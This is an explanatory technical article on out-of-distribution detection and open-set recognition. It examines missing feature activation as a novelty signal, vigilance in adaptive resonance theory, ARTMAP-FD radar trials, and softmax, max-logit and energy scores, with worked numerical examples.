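# Missing feature activation as a signal of novelty and a reason to defer

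## Features, novelty and deference: the terms and the argument

Missing feature activation is a proposed way for a trained neural network to detect inputs unlike those in its training data. During training, a network learns to respond to certain patterns, called features, and a familiar input activates some of them strongly. According to the proposal, an unfamiliar input activates most features only weakly, and software can measure this weakness. The system should then defer, which means withholding its answer and passing the decision to a person or another system. The idea belongs to research on out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition, two overlapping fields that deal with inputs from outside a system's training classes.

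An image classifier trained on photographs of ten aircraft types will wrongly label an eleventh type as one of the ten, because the probabilities it computes cover only those ten types and must add up to one. *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (2013) introduced a set of 10,000 photographs covering 100 aircraft variants. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) run the same test on a larger scale by training classifiers on 50 of these variants and keeping the other 50 back as unknowns.

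### Features and their activation

A feature is a pattern that a trained network has learned to respond to. In the aircraft classifier, one feature might respond to a T-tail (a tailplane mounted on top of the fin) and another to engines under the wing. A feature's activation is how strongly it responds to a given image, perhaps 0.9 when a T-tail is clearly visible and 0.1 when there is none. The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of activations. Later stages use only that list, so a property of the aircraft that doesn't affect any activation cannot affect the answer.

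A feature can be spread across several units of a network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats features as properties of the data, such as "is written in French", that a network stores as directions in its internal activity. A network can store more of these directions than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then overlap, so measuring activity along one also picks up some activity from others.

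The classifier uses the activations to compute one raw score, the logit, for each type. Suppose the logit for a certain regional jet gives a weight of 4 to the T-tail feature and 3 to a feature for engines on the rear fuselage. An image that activates the two at 0.9 and 0.8 gets a logit of 3.6 + 2.4 = 6.0, while an unfamiliar aircraft that activates them at 0.5 and 0.3 gets 2.9. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between logits. With three types, logits of 6, 2 and 0 give the top type a probability of 0.98, and so do logits of 4, 0 and −2. Weaker evidence for every type can therefore leave the stated confidence unchanged. Vaze and colleagues point out that the softmax removes much of the information about magnitude in the logits.

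Single units often respond to several unrelated patterns, so researchers sometimes train a second network to produce a cleaner list. This is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder rewrites the first network's internal activity as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, its decoder rebuilds the original activity from those few, and training reduces the rebuilding error. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, use a common version:

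h(x) = ReLU(TopK(W(x − b) + c))

Here x is the list of numbers that the classifier computes just before the logits, and W, b and c are learned. Multiplying by W gives one score for each dictionary entry, and there are far more entries than numbers in x. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero. With 10,000 entries and k = 32, each image is represented by 10,000 numbers, at most 32 of which are above zero.

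In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) name a dictionary entry by collecting the 25 training images that activate it most strongly and having a vision-language model describe what the images share. Such names call for caution. Shin and Kim cite evidence that SAE features only partly match the directions that drive a network's behaviour, and that training from different random starting points often yields quite different dictionaries. If no dictionary entry responds to some property of an image, the network may lack a feature for that property, or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to recover.

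Feature activity is graded, and an unfamiliar input rarely switches every feature off. Overlapping directions produce small readings for patterns that are absent, and a TopK autoencoder will normally return its k strongest entries for any image, even one of static. The strength of the responses can differ, however, so deciding which ones count as missing requires a cut-off. For example, a familiar image might produce activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and an unfamiliar one 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.25, each image has two active features. With a cut-off of 0.5, the familiar image still has two, but the unfamiliar one has none. (In adaptive resonance theory, a family of models that compare each input with stored categories, a setting called vigilance plays a similar role.) Preprocessing also matters. Shin and Kim rescale every x to length one before encoding it, so their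 autoencoder cannot detect a uniform weakening of all the activity in x.

### What counts as novel

An input is familiar, or in-distribution (ID), if it is of a kind the system was trained on, and novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it is not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, formally defines a distribution as OOD relative to the training distribution if practically all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. For example, a car is OOD for a classifier of animals. This definition compares two distributions and does not refer to a network. Missing activation is an event inside a trained network, so the claim that it signals novelty needs evidence.

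A new class differs from a change of style or quality. A blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, as Zhang and colleagues remark, and a classifier of dogs ought to label it correctly. Researchers call changes of style or quality covariate shift and the appearance of new classes semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, illustrating semantic shift with an unknown bicycle and covariate shift with familiar objects at night. A known aircraft in thick fog still has a correct label among the ten, unlike the eleventh type. But fog may weaken the activations as much as a new type does, so an operator cannot tell from a low reading alone which has occurred. Whether an alarm in fog is a mistake depends on what the alarm is for, since accuracy may well drop in fog too. Below, "novel" means a new class unless stated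 otherwise.

An input can be ambiguous without being novel. A distant silhouette that could be either of two known types is familiar, but a model would split its probability between the two.

Writers on the subject often describe a novel input as lying outside what the system can represent. This description can refer to three situations, which lead to different expectations about feature activation.

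An aircraft may combine known features in a new way. Suppose some of the ten types have a T-tail, others have four engines under the wings, and the eleventh has both, as several military transports do. Both features activate strongly, so a count of active features doesn't reveal that the pairing is new. Detecting that requires a record of which features normally occur together.

A new type may instead share most of its features with a known one, as a stretched version of an airliner does. Vaze and colleagues sort unknown classes into easy, medium and hard according to their similarity to the training classes. For birds, they compare species by how often each of 312 labelled visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, occurs in each species. Their 50 unknown aircraft variants divide into 20 easy, 17 medium and 13 hard. Other authors call inputs that resemble the training classes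 near-OOD and inputs that do not far-OOD. According to Shin and Kim, a far-OOD input largely fails to activate the features typical of the class the network assigns to it, while a near-OOD input activates them much as a familiar input would.

The most literal case is a distinctive property that no feature captures. If none of the ten types has canards (small wings ahead of the main wing), training is unlikely to have produced a feature for them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases an objection on this point. A network trained to separate trucks from cars learns features that do so. A dog may happen to match some of those features, and the training did not require one that sets dogs apart. Without a feature for canards, the activations depend on the rest of the input and not on the canards themselves. An aircraft with canards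 that otherwise resembles a known jet will produce nearly the same list as that jet, while one with an odd shape throughout may produce a weak list.

### Scores and error rates

A familiarity score is any number computed from the activations that is meant to be high for familiar inputs and low for novel ones. The largest logit is a simple example. A detector compares the score with a threshold and flags whatever falls below it. Suppose one such detector scores 100 photographs of known aircraft types and 100 of new ones, and the scores fall into three bands:

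| Familiarity score | Known types | New types |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 5 |
| Middle | 15 | 25 |
| Low | 5 | 70 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, though many papers report AUROC on a scale of 100. The table gives an AUROC of 0.92, counting ties as half. AUROC requires no threshold. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* that it also does not change with the proportions of familiar and novel images.

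A working system needs a threshold, and FPR95 describes performance at one. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector handles 95% of one group correctly, then measures the error rate on the other. If the detector accepts the high and middle bands, it accepts 95 of the known aircraft and 30 of the new ones, for an FPR95 of 30%. If the same detector, with the same scores, flags the middle and low bands, it flags 95 of the new aircraft and 20 of the known ones, for an FPR95 of 20%. Karmacharya and colleagues define FPR95 in the first way, as the share of novel inputs accepted. Zhang and colleagues treat novel inputs as the positive class, which makes it the share of familiar inputs flagged. Becktor and colleagues found papers that cite one another and switch between the two definitions without explanation. Lower is better under both, and a detector with no information scores about 95%,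 so an FPR95 of 60% is poor but much better than chance.

### The argument in four premises

The case for deferring when features fail to respond runs as follows:

1. Familiar inputs strongly activate some learned features.
2. Novel inputs do not.
3. The system can read the difference reliably.
4. A low reading is a good reason to defer.

Premise 1 fails when ordinary members of a known class produce weak responses. A hangar door may hide half the aircraft, or the photo may have been taken from an odd angle. Some classes are also recognisable mainly by what they lack. A glider has no engines, so it may activate few features unless the network has learned one for a bare wing. Such cases cause some false alarms but little other harm if they are scattered, whereas if they cluster in one class, the system will routinely defer on that class.

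The claim that novel inputs barely activate the learned features is harder to defend. New combinations of known features contradict it outright, and close relatives of known types nearly do. If the claim is meant to hold for all novel inputs, one well-documented kind that activates the features strongly is enough to refute it. An AUROC tests a weaker version, that novel inputs tend to activate the learned features less than familiar inputs do, which can be true despite many such exceptions. But the weaker version also supports less. If only some novel inputs produce low activation, a low reading is still informative, but a high reading gives no assurance that the input is familiar.

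Premise 3 requires a usable reading on a single image, which even a real average difference may not provide. The scores of the two groups can overlap so much that every threshold produces too many errors of one kind or the other. Designers also have to set the threshold in advance, usually with many familiar inputs and few or no novel ones. Li and colleagues argue that only a few feature dimensions help to separate any particular kind of novel input from familiar ones, and that designers cannot tell from the training data which dimensions those will be. A detector that catches one sort of unknown aircraft but misses another at the same threshold would count against the premise.

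A classifier has reason to defer on a new class because it has "no hope of reaching a correct label", in the words of Li and colleagues, so deferring loses no correct answer. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which could make unsafe decisions if it forced every object into a training category. But premise 4 is about low readings, and a low reading is only a sign of a new class. If most low readings come from known aircraft in fog that the classifier would have labelled correctly, deferring loses those correct answers. The premise also fails if the person who receives the case knows no more about the eleventh aircraft than the classifier does, or if waiting for that person does more harm than a wrong answer would.

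## Vigilance in adaptive resonance theory

Adaptive resonance theory (ART) is a theory of how brains learn to recognise objects and events. It is also the basis for a family of neural networks that compare each input with stored categories and respond differently when none of them fits. Stephen Grossberg introduced the theory in 1976 and developed it further with Gail Carpenter. Novelty is central to the theory, though not as a reason to defer. In *Adaptive resonance theory*, Grossberg (2013) calls the problem he set out to solve the stability–plasticity dilemma. A brain must learn new things quickly without erasing what it already knows. For example, people can learn a new friend's face without forgetting their family's faces.

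Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen (1991) point out in *Fuzzy ART* that a network that learns by reducing its errors would lose much of its earlier learning if it changed its weights enough to remove the whole error on every new input. ART networks avoid this loss by letting an input alter a category only if it already fits that category well enough. An input that fits none gets a new category, and the old ones stay unchanged. A setting called vigilance (ρ) determines how good the fit must be.

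### The fuzzy ART cycle

Fuzzy ART is the best-known network of the family. Its input is a list a of M numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the strength of one feature. The designer supplies these features, and the network learns only the categories, storing each as a list of weights w. In the formulas below, |x| is the sum of the numbers in a list x, and x∧y takes the smaller of two numbers at each position. Every input goes through the same steps:

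1. The network extends a to A = (a, 1 − a), which is called complement coding. A feature with strength 0.9 now also contributes 0.1 for its absence, and |A| equals M for every input.
2. For each category the network computes the choice function T = |A∧w| / (α + |w|), where α is a small positive constant. The category with the largest T wins.
3. The network computes the winner's match, |A∧w| / |A|, and compares it with ρ.
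4. If the match is at least ρ, the network accepts the category and lowers its weights towards A∧w. With fast learning, the weights go all the way there in one step.
5. If the match is below ρ, a reset switches the winner off for as long as this input lasts, and the search moves on to the category with the next highest T.
6. If every stored category fails, an unused one takes the input. Its weights all start at 1, so its match is 1 and it passes at any vigilance.

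ART researchers call T the category's activation. It is easily confused with the match because both have |A∧w| as the numerator. T divides this by the stored weights, giving the share of the stored pattern that is present in the input. The match divides it by the input, giving the share of the input that the stored pattern accounts for. In fuzzy ART, T only ranks the categories. Some category will have the highest T even for an input unlike anything in memory, so a separate test must check whether the best candidate is good enough.

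With fast learning, each category amounts to a box. For every feature it records the smallest and the largest value among the inputs it has absorbed, and the weights are the lower limits followed by 1 minus the upper limits. If the size of a box is the sum of its side lengths, it equals M − |w|. Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, explain that the match in effect measures how large the box would become if it stretched to take in the new input:

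match = 1 − (size of the stretched box) / M

A vigilance of ρ therefore limits every box to a size of M(1 − ρ). Higher vigilance produces more categories, each narrower. The theory does not specify the right value. Brito da Silva and colleagues remark that the user must choose the vigilance instead of the number of clusters.

### Fit and total activity

Suppose a network has two features and one category, whose members have ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 on the first feature and from 0.3 to 0.5 on the second. The category's box is [0.2, 0.4] × [0.3, 0.5], and its weights are w = (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5).

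An input of (0.3, 0.4) lies inside the box. Complement coding turns it into A = (0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6). The weight is the smaller number at every position, so |A∧w| = 1.6 and the match is 1.6/2 = 0.8. An input of (0.9, 0.9) becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Then A∧w = (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), which adds up to 0.7, and the match is 0.35. At a vigilance of 0.5, the network accepts the first input and resets on the second, which then gets its own category.

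The unfamiliar input's original values add up to 1.8 and the familiar input's to 0.7, so a detector that flagged low total activity would have flagged the familiar input by mistake. After complement coding, both inputs add up to 2, so their totals can't distinguish them. They differ in how much of their activity matches the stored category, which is 0.7 for the unfamiliar input and 1.6 for the familiar one.

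ART has something like missing activation, but it appears only after a comparison. In the network that Carpenter and colleagues describe, the winning category sends its stored pattern back to the features as an expectation, which suppresses activity that it does not confirm. If too little activity remains, a reset follows. Because the reset depends on activity relative to the expectation, an input can cause one even when it strongly activates many features.

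Complement coding also helps with classes that are recognisable by what they lack, such as gliders. An engine feature near 0 has a complement near 1, so the absence of engines adds to the match with the glider category. Carpenter and colleagues describe the complement half of the weights as encoding features that are "critically absent".

Vigilance also affects what the network will later treat as familiar. At ρ = 0.3, the input (0.9, 0.9) would have passed, and the box would have stretched to [0.2, 0.9] × [0.3, 0.9]. The old input (0.3, 0.4) would still lie inside the box, but its match would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.35. An input such as (0.8, 0.4) would also lie inside, although it resembles neither (0.3, 0.4) nor (0.9, 0.9).

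### ARTMAP-FD and familiar inputs in large boxes

This drop in match causes problems when a network has broad categories. Fuzzy ARTMAP, a version of fuzzy ART that learns from labelled examples, attaches a class to each category. If the winning category predicts the wrong class during training, the network raises its vigilance just enough to reject that category and searches again. Otherwise vigilance usually stays at its baseline of zero, which keeps the number of categories small and lets the boxes grow.

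Suppose training has produced the box [0, 1] × [0, 0.8], with weights (0, 0, 0, 0.2). The input (0.3, 0.4) lies well inside it, but |A∧w| is only 0.2 and the match is 0.1. Every other input in the box has the same match, so any vigilance above 0.1 rejects them all. This match is also lower than the 0.35 between the small box and an input clearly outside it.

The conflict arises because the test is stricter in use than it was in training. If vigilance were held at 0.5 in both, no box could have grown beyond size 1, and every input inside a box would pass. Carpenter, Rubin and Streilein considered this solution for recognising aircraft by radar in *Threshold Determination for ARTMAP-FD Familiarity Discrimination* (1997). They report that accurate results required a vigilance close to 1, which made the network create far too many categories during training.

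Their alternative, ARTMAP-FD (for "familiarity discrimination"), trains exactly as fuzzy ARTMAP does but scores new inputs differently:

familiarity = |A∧w| / |w|

This score is the winning category's activation T divided by the highest value T can reach for that category. It equals 1 for every input inside the box, however large the box is. If the score is no higher than a chosen threshold, the network does not assign a class. The table compares the two measures, treating each box as the only category in its network.

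| Category box | Input | Match | ARTMAP-FD familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.4] × [0.3, 0.5] | (0.3, 0.4), inside | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| [0.2, 0.4] × [0.3, 0.5] | (0.9, 0.9), outside | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| [0, 1] × [0, 0.8] | (0.3, 0.4), inside | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| [0, 1] × [0, 0.8] | (0.5, 0.9), outside | 0.05 | 0.50 |

No single vigilance value sorts these four inputs correctly by match, but any familiarity threshold from 0.5 to just below 1 does. Let s be the size of the box and d the distance from the input to the box, summed over the features. The match is 1 − (s + d)/M and the familiarity is 1 − d/(M − s). A larger box therefore lowers the match even for an input inside it, where d is zero, but the familiarity of that input stays at 1.

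Box size still affects the familiarity of inputs outside the box. An input 0.1 outside loses about 0.06 of its familiarity with the small box and 0.5 with the large one, so a broad category tolerates less deviation beyond its edges than a narrow one. A familiarity of 1 also doesn't guarantee that training included similar inputs. A category trained only on (0, 0) and (1, 0.8) would have the same large box and would give (0.5, 0.4) a familiarity of 1, although training had included nothing near it. New combinations of known features can therefore go undetected. If the members of a class have either of two features but never both, and one category covers them all, its box includes the corner where both are strong.

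ARTMAP-FD thus takes its novelty signal from activation, which fuzzy ARTMAP discards after ranking the categories. But this signal is the activation of the best-fitting category relative to that category's maximum, and it gives little information about how many features are active or how strongly. Some scores for deep networks, such as the largest logit, likewise measure the response of the winning class.

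### Radar trials

Granger, Grossberg and colleagues (1998), in *Familiarity Discrimination of Radar Pulses*, tested ARTMAP-FD on simulated aircraft and recordings of real radars. They define the hit rate as the share of familiar inputs that the network accepts as familiar, and the false alarm rate as the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts, so a false alarm is a missed novelty.

The simulated aircraft came in 36 designs, combining six wing positions with six wing lengths, and the network trained on 18 of them. Each input was a radar range profile, which describes how a target reflects a pulse along its length. A profile had 2,400 components, from 60 distance bins at each of 40 frequencies. From a single view, the network accepted 0.77 of the familiar aircraft (the hit rate) and 0.24 of the unfamiliar ones (the false alarm rate). With 100 views of each target, taken over five simulated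 seconds, the rates improved to 0.99 and 0.06.

For the longer test, the network averaged its familiarity scores over the views. Neither the features nor the categories changed, so the two groups did differ, and the single-view errors must have come largely from noise in individual scores. Averaging can help a radar that tracks an aircraft for several seconds, but not a classifier that receives only one photograph. When Granger and colleagues repeated the 100-view test using the ordinary match as the score, the trade-off between hits and false alarms was worse.

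The real recordings consisted of 800 pulses from 12 ship-borne navigation radars, each pulse described by 15 numbers. The network trained on pulses from nine radars and was tested on further pulses from those nine and all the pulses from the other three. Averaged over four different choices of the nine training radars, the hit rate was 0.95 and the false alarm rate was 0.02.

Granger and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which did about as well. Their nearest-neighbour detector stores all the training pulses and labels a new one unfamiliar if it lies too far from the closest. With a single neighbour it reached 0.94 and 0.13, and an extended version that used 25 neighbours reached 0.93 and 0.02. ARTMAP-FD's main advantage was that it needed less memory. Its categories took up the space of 21 patterns on average, while the nearest-neighbour detector stored 446. On the simulated aircraft,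 the nearest-neighbour detector rejected every unfamiliar target but accepted only 11% to 14% of the familiar ones, which Granger and colleagues attribute to a badly placed threshold. The radar results are good evidence that distance from stored examples can reveal a new class, but they don't show that ART measures that distance more accurately than other methods.

Granger, Rubin and colleagues (2000) ran a larger experiment in *Classification of incomplete data using the fuzzy ARTMAP neural network*. They used 52,192 pulses from 15 types of radar and trained on 13 types at a time. Over 20 selections of training types, the average hit rate was 99.7% and the average false alarm rate was 3.2%, both higher than in the smaller experiment. However, all the pulses came from one 16-second field trial, so the familiar test pulses probably resembled the training pulses more closely than pulses recorded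 on another day would have.

### Setting the threshold

ARTMAP-FD needs a familiarity threshold before it is used, and Carpenter and colleagues compared two ways of choosing one. One is to hold some classes out of training, treat them as unknown, and pick the threshold with the largest gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Granger and colleagues used this method to set the threshold for the 12 ship radars. The method requires examples from classes outside the training set, which a designer may not have.

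The other method chooses the threshold using events during training. When the network assigns an input to a category of the correct class, the input's familiarity score just before the category learns from it shows how a familiar input typically scores. When the network assigns an input to a category of the wrong class, the score is used as a substitute for that of an unfamiliar input. For single views of the 36 simulated aircraft, the chosen threshold gave a hit rate of 0.77 and a false alarm rate of 0.24, compared with 0.77 and 0.23 for the best threshold in hindsight.

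This result is striking for a method that uses no unknown classes, but the method assumes that an unknown class will match the stored categories about as poorly as one known class matches another's. That was likely in the simulation because Carpenter and colleagues drew the known and unknown aircraft at random from the same grid of wing shapes. An unknown aircraft could score above the threshold if it resembled a known one more closely than the known ones resembled each other.

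*A Switching Mechanism for Selecting Environment-Adaptive Personalized Gains in Hearing Aids* (2026) describes a hearing aid that groups stretches of sound into environments, and says that a vigilance tuned on one dataset may not suit another. The device therefore calculates its vigilance from the incoming sound, without labels. It measures the typical difference between the two halves of a stretch and the typical difference between successive stretches, then sets the limit halfway between them.

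Further training can make a threshold unreliable even when the system stays in the same place. Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, note that the match is a natural basis for a rule for abstaining. But after they trained networks on deliberately altered inputs to make the networks more robust, a higher match no longer reliably meant a correct answer. They conclude that any rule for rejecting inputs or passing them to a person needs to be validated again after such training.

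### Learning a new category or deferring

The networks that withhold an answer are modified versions of ART. Standard ART responds to a failed match by searching and then learning, which is awkward for deference. In the worked example at a vigilance of 0.5, the input (0.9, 0.9) fails to match the existing category and gets a new one with weights (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1). If the same input arrives again, its match is 1. The network therefore signals novelty only the first time, then treats the input as familiar even though nobody has said what it is.

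The signal can even disappear. Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen fed a fuzzy ART network random points from a square at a vigilance of 0.4. The fourth point was too far from the first category, so it started a second one, and eventually eight category boxes covered the whole square. After that, every input lay inside some box and so would pass the test.

Grossberg believes that brains work in a similar way. He proposes that the nonspecific thalamus and the hippocampal system detect mismatches. He suggests that a mismatch triggers a burst of arousal that reaches all active categories equally, because the detecting system has no information about which one caused the error. He also proposes that acetylcholine, whose release is controlled by the nucleus basalis, raises vigilance, and that unusually high vigilance leads some autistic people to form overly specific categories. Grossberg cites physiological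 and psychological findings that fit these proposals, but the proposals are his own interpretation, and the engineering results do not depend on them.

A network can learn from unfamiliar inputs and still defer on them. In their trial with 15 radar types, Granger and colleagues compared a network that only flagged unfamiliar pulses with one that also grouped them into new categories. Detection barely changed, with a hit rate of 99.8% and a false alarm rate of 3.3%. The new groups agreed moderately well with the true radar types, scoring 0.783 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Such a network could group an unknown radar's pulses for an analyst, who would still have to name the radar.

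In *Continuous learning of contact episodes from proprioceptive sensors in industrial assembly scenarios*, Bargsten, Rakovitis and colleagues (2025) at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) applied the mismatch signal to robotic assembly. A robot arm lowered a brake drum onto a wheel hub about ten times while a fuzzy ART variant classified the forces at the gripper. In one attempt, 204 seconds into the recording, the drum began to jam. The forces fitted no stored category, so the network created a new one. Detecting a jam is meant to let the robot start again before the forces become excessive, and Bargsten and colleagues also suggest passing novel contacts on for inspection.

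This was a single staged jam, and they acknowledge that the spike is clearly visible in the raw signal, so a simple force limit might also have caught it. A new category also does not always signal trouble. The first input to an empty network always creates one, so the control software has to distinguish ordinary early learning from a later surprise.

A follow-up by Rakovitis, Origanti and colleagues (2026) separates the two stages more clearly. They train the classifier on contact forces from correctly aligned parts. The robot proceeds to insertion if the contact is familiar and tries the alignment again if it is not. Across 47 assemblies, their full system succeeded 83% of the time, against 29.8% for a conventional non-adaptive controller. The system also adjusts the stiffness of the arm as it works, so the novelty test accounts for an unknown part of the gain. Retrying also takes less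 effort than calling a person, and it suits faults that a second attempt can fix.

### Limits of the input coding

All these networks compare inputs only on the features they receive. Bargsten and colleagues convert short windows of the force signal into frequencies before classification. They point out that the network can therefore recognise short episodes but not sequences of them. If the movements in an assembly were each normal but came in the wrong order, every window could match a stored category.

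The radar trial with 15 types used three features: radio frequency, pulse width and the interval between pulses. The recordings also included each pulse's direction of arrival, but the classifier did not use it. A new radar type with familiar values on all three features would have received a high familiarity score, even if it was very unusual in other ways. Raising the threshold would not have helped, because the network would have received the same values for the new radar as for a known one.

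A gap in the input can also produce the opposite error, making a familiar input look new. When a sensor fails, its feature has no value, which is different from a value of zero. Suppose the second reading is missing for the familiar input (0.3, 0.4), and the software enters zero for both the feature and its complement. The coded input is then (0.3, 0, 0.7, 0), and its familiarity with the small box falls from 1 to 0.5, as if half of the stored pattern were absent. Leaving the same positions out of the weights as well restores the score to 1. Granger and colleagues compared such remedies on radar pulses with missing readings, judging each by how often the network named the correct radar. Ignoring the missing positions in both the input and the weights worked best, and filling them with zeros worked much worse.

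## Open-set recognition and the scores it uses

An ART network stores each category as a box, so an input can lie outside all of them. An ordinary classifier instead assigns every input to one of its classes. In open-set recognition, a classifier must label inputs from the known classes correctly and reject inputs from classes absent from training. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) first formally defined this task in *Toward Open Set Recognition*.

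### Neighbouring tasks

Several other tasks resemble open-set recognition, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by what each requires. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single group and looks for departures from it. A camera that checks parts for defects doesn't need to tell one normal part from another, and a defect may be only a change in appearance, such as a scratch. Novelty detection looks only for new classes, and it also doesn't require the system to classify the known ones. Its users usually want the system to learn from the new examples, much as ART does.

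Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is usually the same problem as open-set recognition, though the name also covers methods that model the data without classifying it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Open-set researchers often test methods by splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD researchers often take their novel inputs from a different dataset, which can make those inputs easier to tell apart from the known ones.

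An input can also be unusual without being novel. Li and colleagues point out that an anomaly may come from a sparse region of the training distribution. A known airliner in a one-off paint scheme would be an example.

Being unsure which known class an input belongs to is different from the input belonging to none of them. Classifiers with a "reject option", which abstain when the probability of a label is close to chance, were designed for ambiguous inputs, such as a distant silhouette that fits two known types. *Learning and the Unknown* says that "uncertain is not unknown", and adds that a system may not be uncertain about an unknown input. Training an extra "other" class doesn't solve the problem either, because no training set can contain every kind of input that might turn up.

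### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues consider a recogniser f for a single class, where f(x) is 1 if it accepts the input x and 0 if it does not. Open space, O, is the part of the feature space far from the training examples. S is a ball large enough to hold both the training examples of the class and the open space that f accepts. The open space risk is then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

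Open space risk is the share of a recogniser's accepted region that lies far from any training example. Suppose a recogniser for one aircraft type accepts a region with an area of 100, of which 5 lies near training photographs. Its risk is 0.95. A tighter recogniser that accepts an area of 6, including the same 5, has a risk of about 0.17.

A recogniser that accepted almost nothing could have a low open-space risk, R_O. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E measures errors on the training data and λ balances the two.

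Ordinary classifiers do badly on the first term. A linear classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs draws a plane and labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from any photograph of a dog, so a raccoon on that side is labelled a dog. Suppose the training examples fit inside a ball of radius r, and count the region between that ball and a larger one of radius R as open space. For a plane through the centre, the risk is 1 − (r/R)^d, where d is the number of features. With two features and R ten times r, the risk is already 0.99.

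A classifier with several classes assigns each point to the class with the highest logit. The regions of the known classes therefore fill the whole space, and no region is left for inputs that belong to none of them. Rejecting inputs with a low top probability doesn't necessarily solve this. Bendale and Boult (2015) explain in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that any increase in the top logit raises its probability and lowers the others, so a classifier can be most confident about points far from its training data.

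The definition does not specify which space to use or how to measure distance in it. Bendale and Boult argue for using a space computed by the network rather than raw pixels. But if the network's features place an unknown aircraft right beside a known type, the aircraft is not in open space, and a recogniser with no open space risk could still accept it.

Scheirer and colleagues also propose a measure of how open a test is:

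openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the system has to identify. Vaze and colleagues split aircraft variants into 50 known and 50 unknown classes, which gives an openness of 1 − √(100/150), or about 18%. The formula only counts classes, so openness would be the same if the 50 unknown classes were unrelated to aircraft.

### Softmax probability, maximum logit and energy

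Designers can compute a familiarity score from a network's logits or from its feature activations. Most of the basic scores are several years old but are still standard baselines. In 2026, Shin and Kim included five of the six described here among the detectors they tried to improve.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, and the score is the largest of the resulting probabilities. It is a poor absolute measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%. The score can still be used with a threshold because, they argue, novel inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than familiar ones.

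The table compares this score with two others for a classifier of three aircraft types. Energy, explained below, is normally low for familiar inputs, so the table gives its negative.

| Image | Logits | Top probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear view of a known type | (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.00 |
| B: every logit lower by 5 | (5, −3, −4) | 0.9995 | 5 | 5.00 |
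| C: every logit halved | (5, 1, 0.5) | 0.971 | 5 | 5.03 |
| D: two types fit equally well | (10, 10, 1) | 0.500 | 10 | 10.69 |

Each exponential shrinks by the same factor, about 148, between A and B, so the factor cancels in the division. A drop like this could occur if a feature that supports all three types equally, such as one for wings, did not activate. The argument for deferring relies on this kind of loss of evidence, but the softmax output doesn't show it at all.

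Some kinds of weakening still change the softmax probabilities. Halving all the activations also halves the logits, apart from any constant terms. In image C, this halves the gaps between the types' logits and lowers the top probability, though only to 0.971. The maximum softmax probability measures disagreement between classes, so missing activation affects it only by changing those gaps.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, use the largest logit itself as the score. They were mainly concerned with cases like image D. When a dataset has hundreds of classes, many of them look alike, and the softmax spreads its probability over the similar ones. A familiar image then gets a low softmax score because its exact class is hard to determine. The maximum logit is 10 for both A and D, and 5 for B and C. It measures the amount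 of activation, but only as weighted for the best-fitting class, much like the familiarity score in ARTMAP-FD.

Li and colleagues group scores of this kind together as measures of whether the model is uncertain about the label. That describes the softmax score well but the maximum logit less well, since image D gets the full score of 10 even though the model is as uncertain as it can be between two types.

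The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, adds up the evidence for all the classes:

E(x) = −log(e^(logit 1) + e^(logit 2) + … + e^(logit K))

When one logit is far above the rest, the negative energy is almost equal to it, as in the first three rows of the table. Liu and colleagues also derive a relation that explains what goes wrong in the softmax:

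log(top probability) = maximum logit − negative energy

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the useful difference. In their real example, which resembles A and B, a classifier of everyday objects and animals gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

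Adding up evidence has a drawback when there are many classes. An image with a logit of 5 for each of 1,000 classes has a negative energy of about 11.9. An image with one logit of 10 and 999 logits of 0 has a negative energy of only about 10.0, so the energy score ranks the image with no clear class as more familiar.

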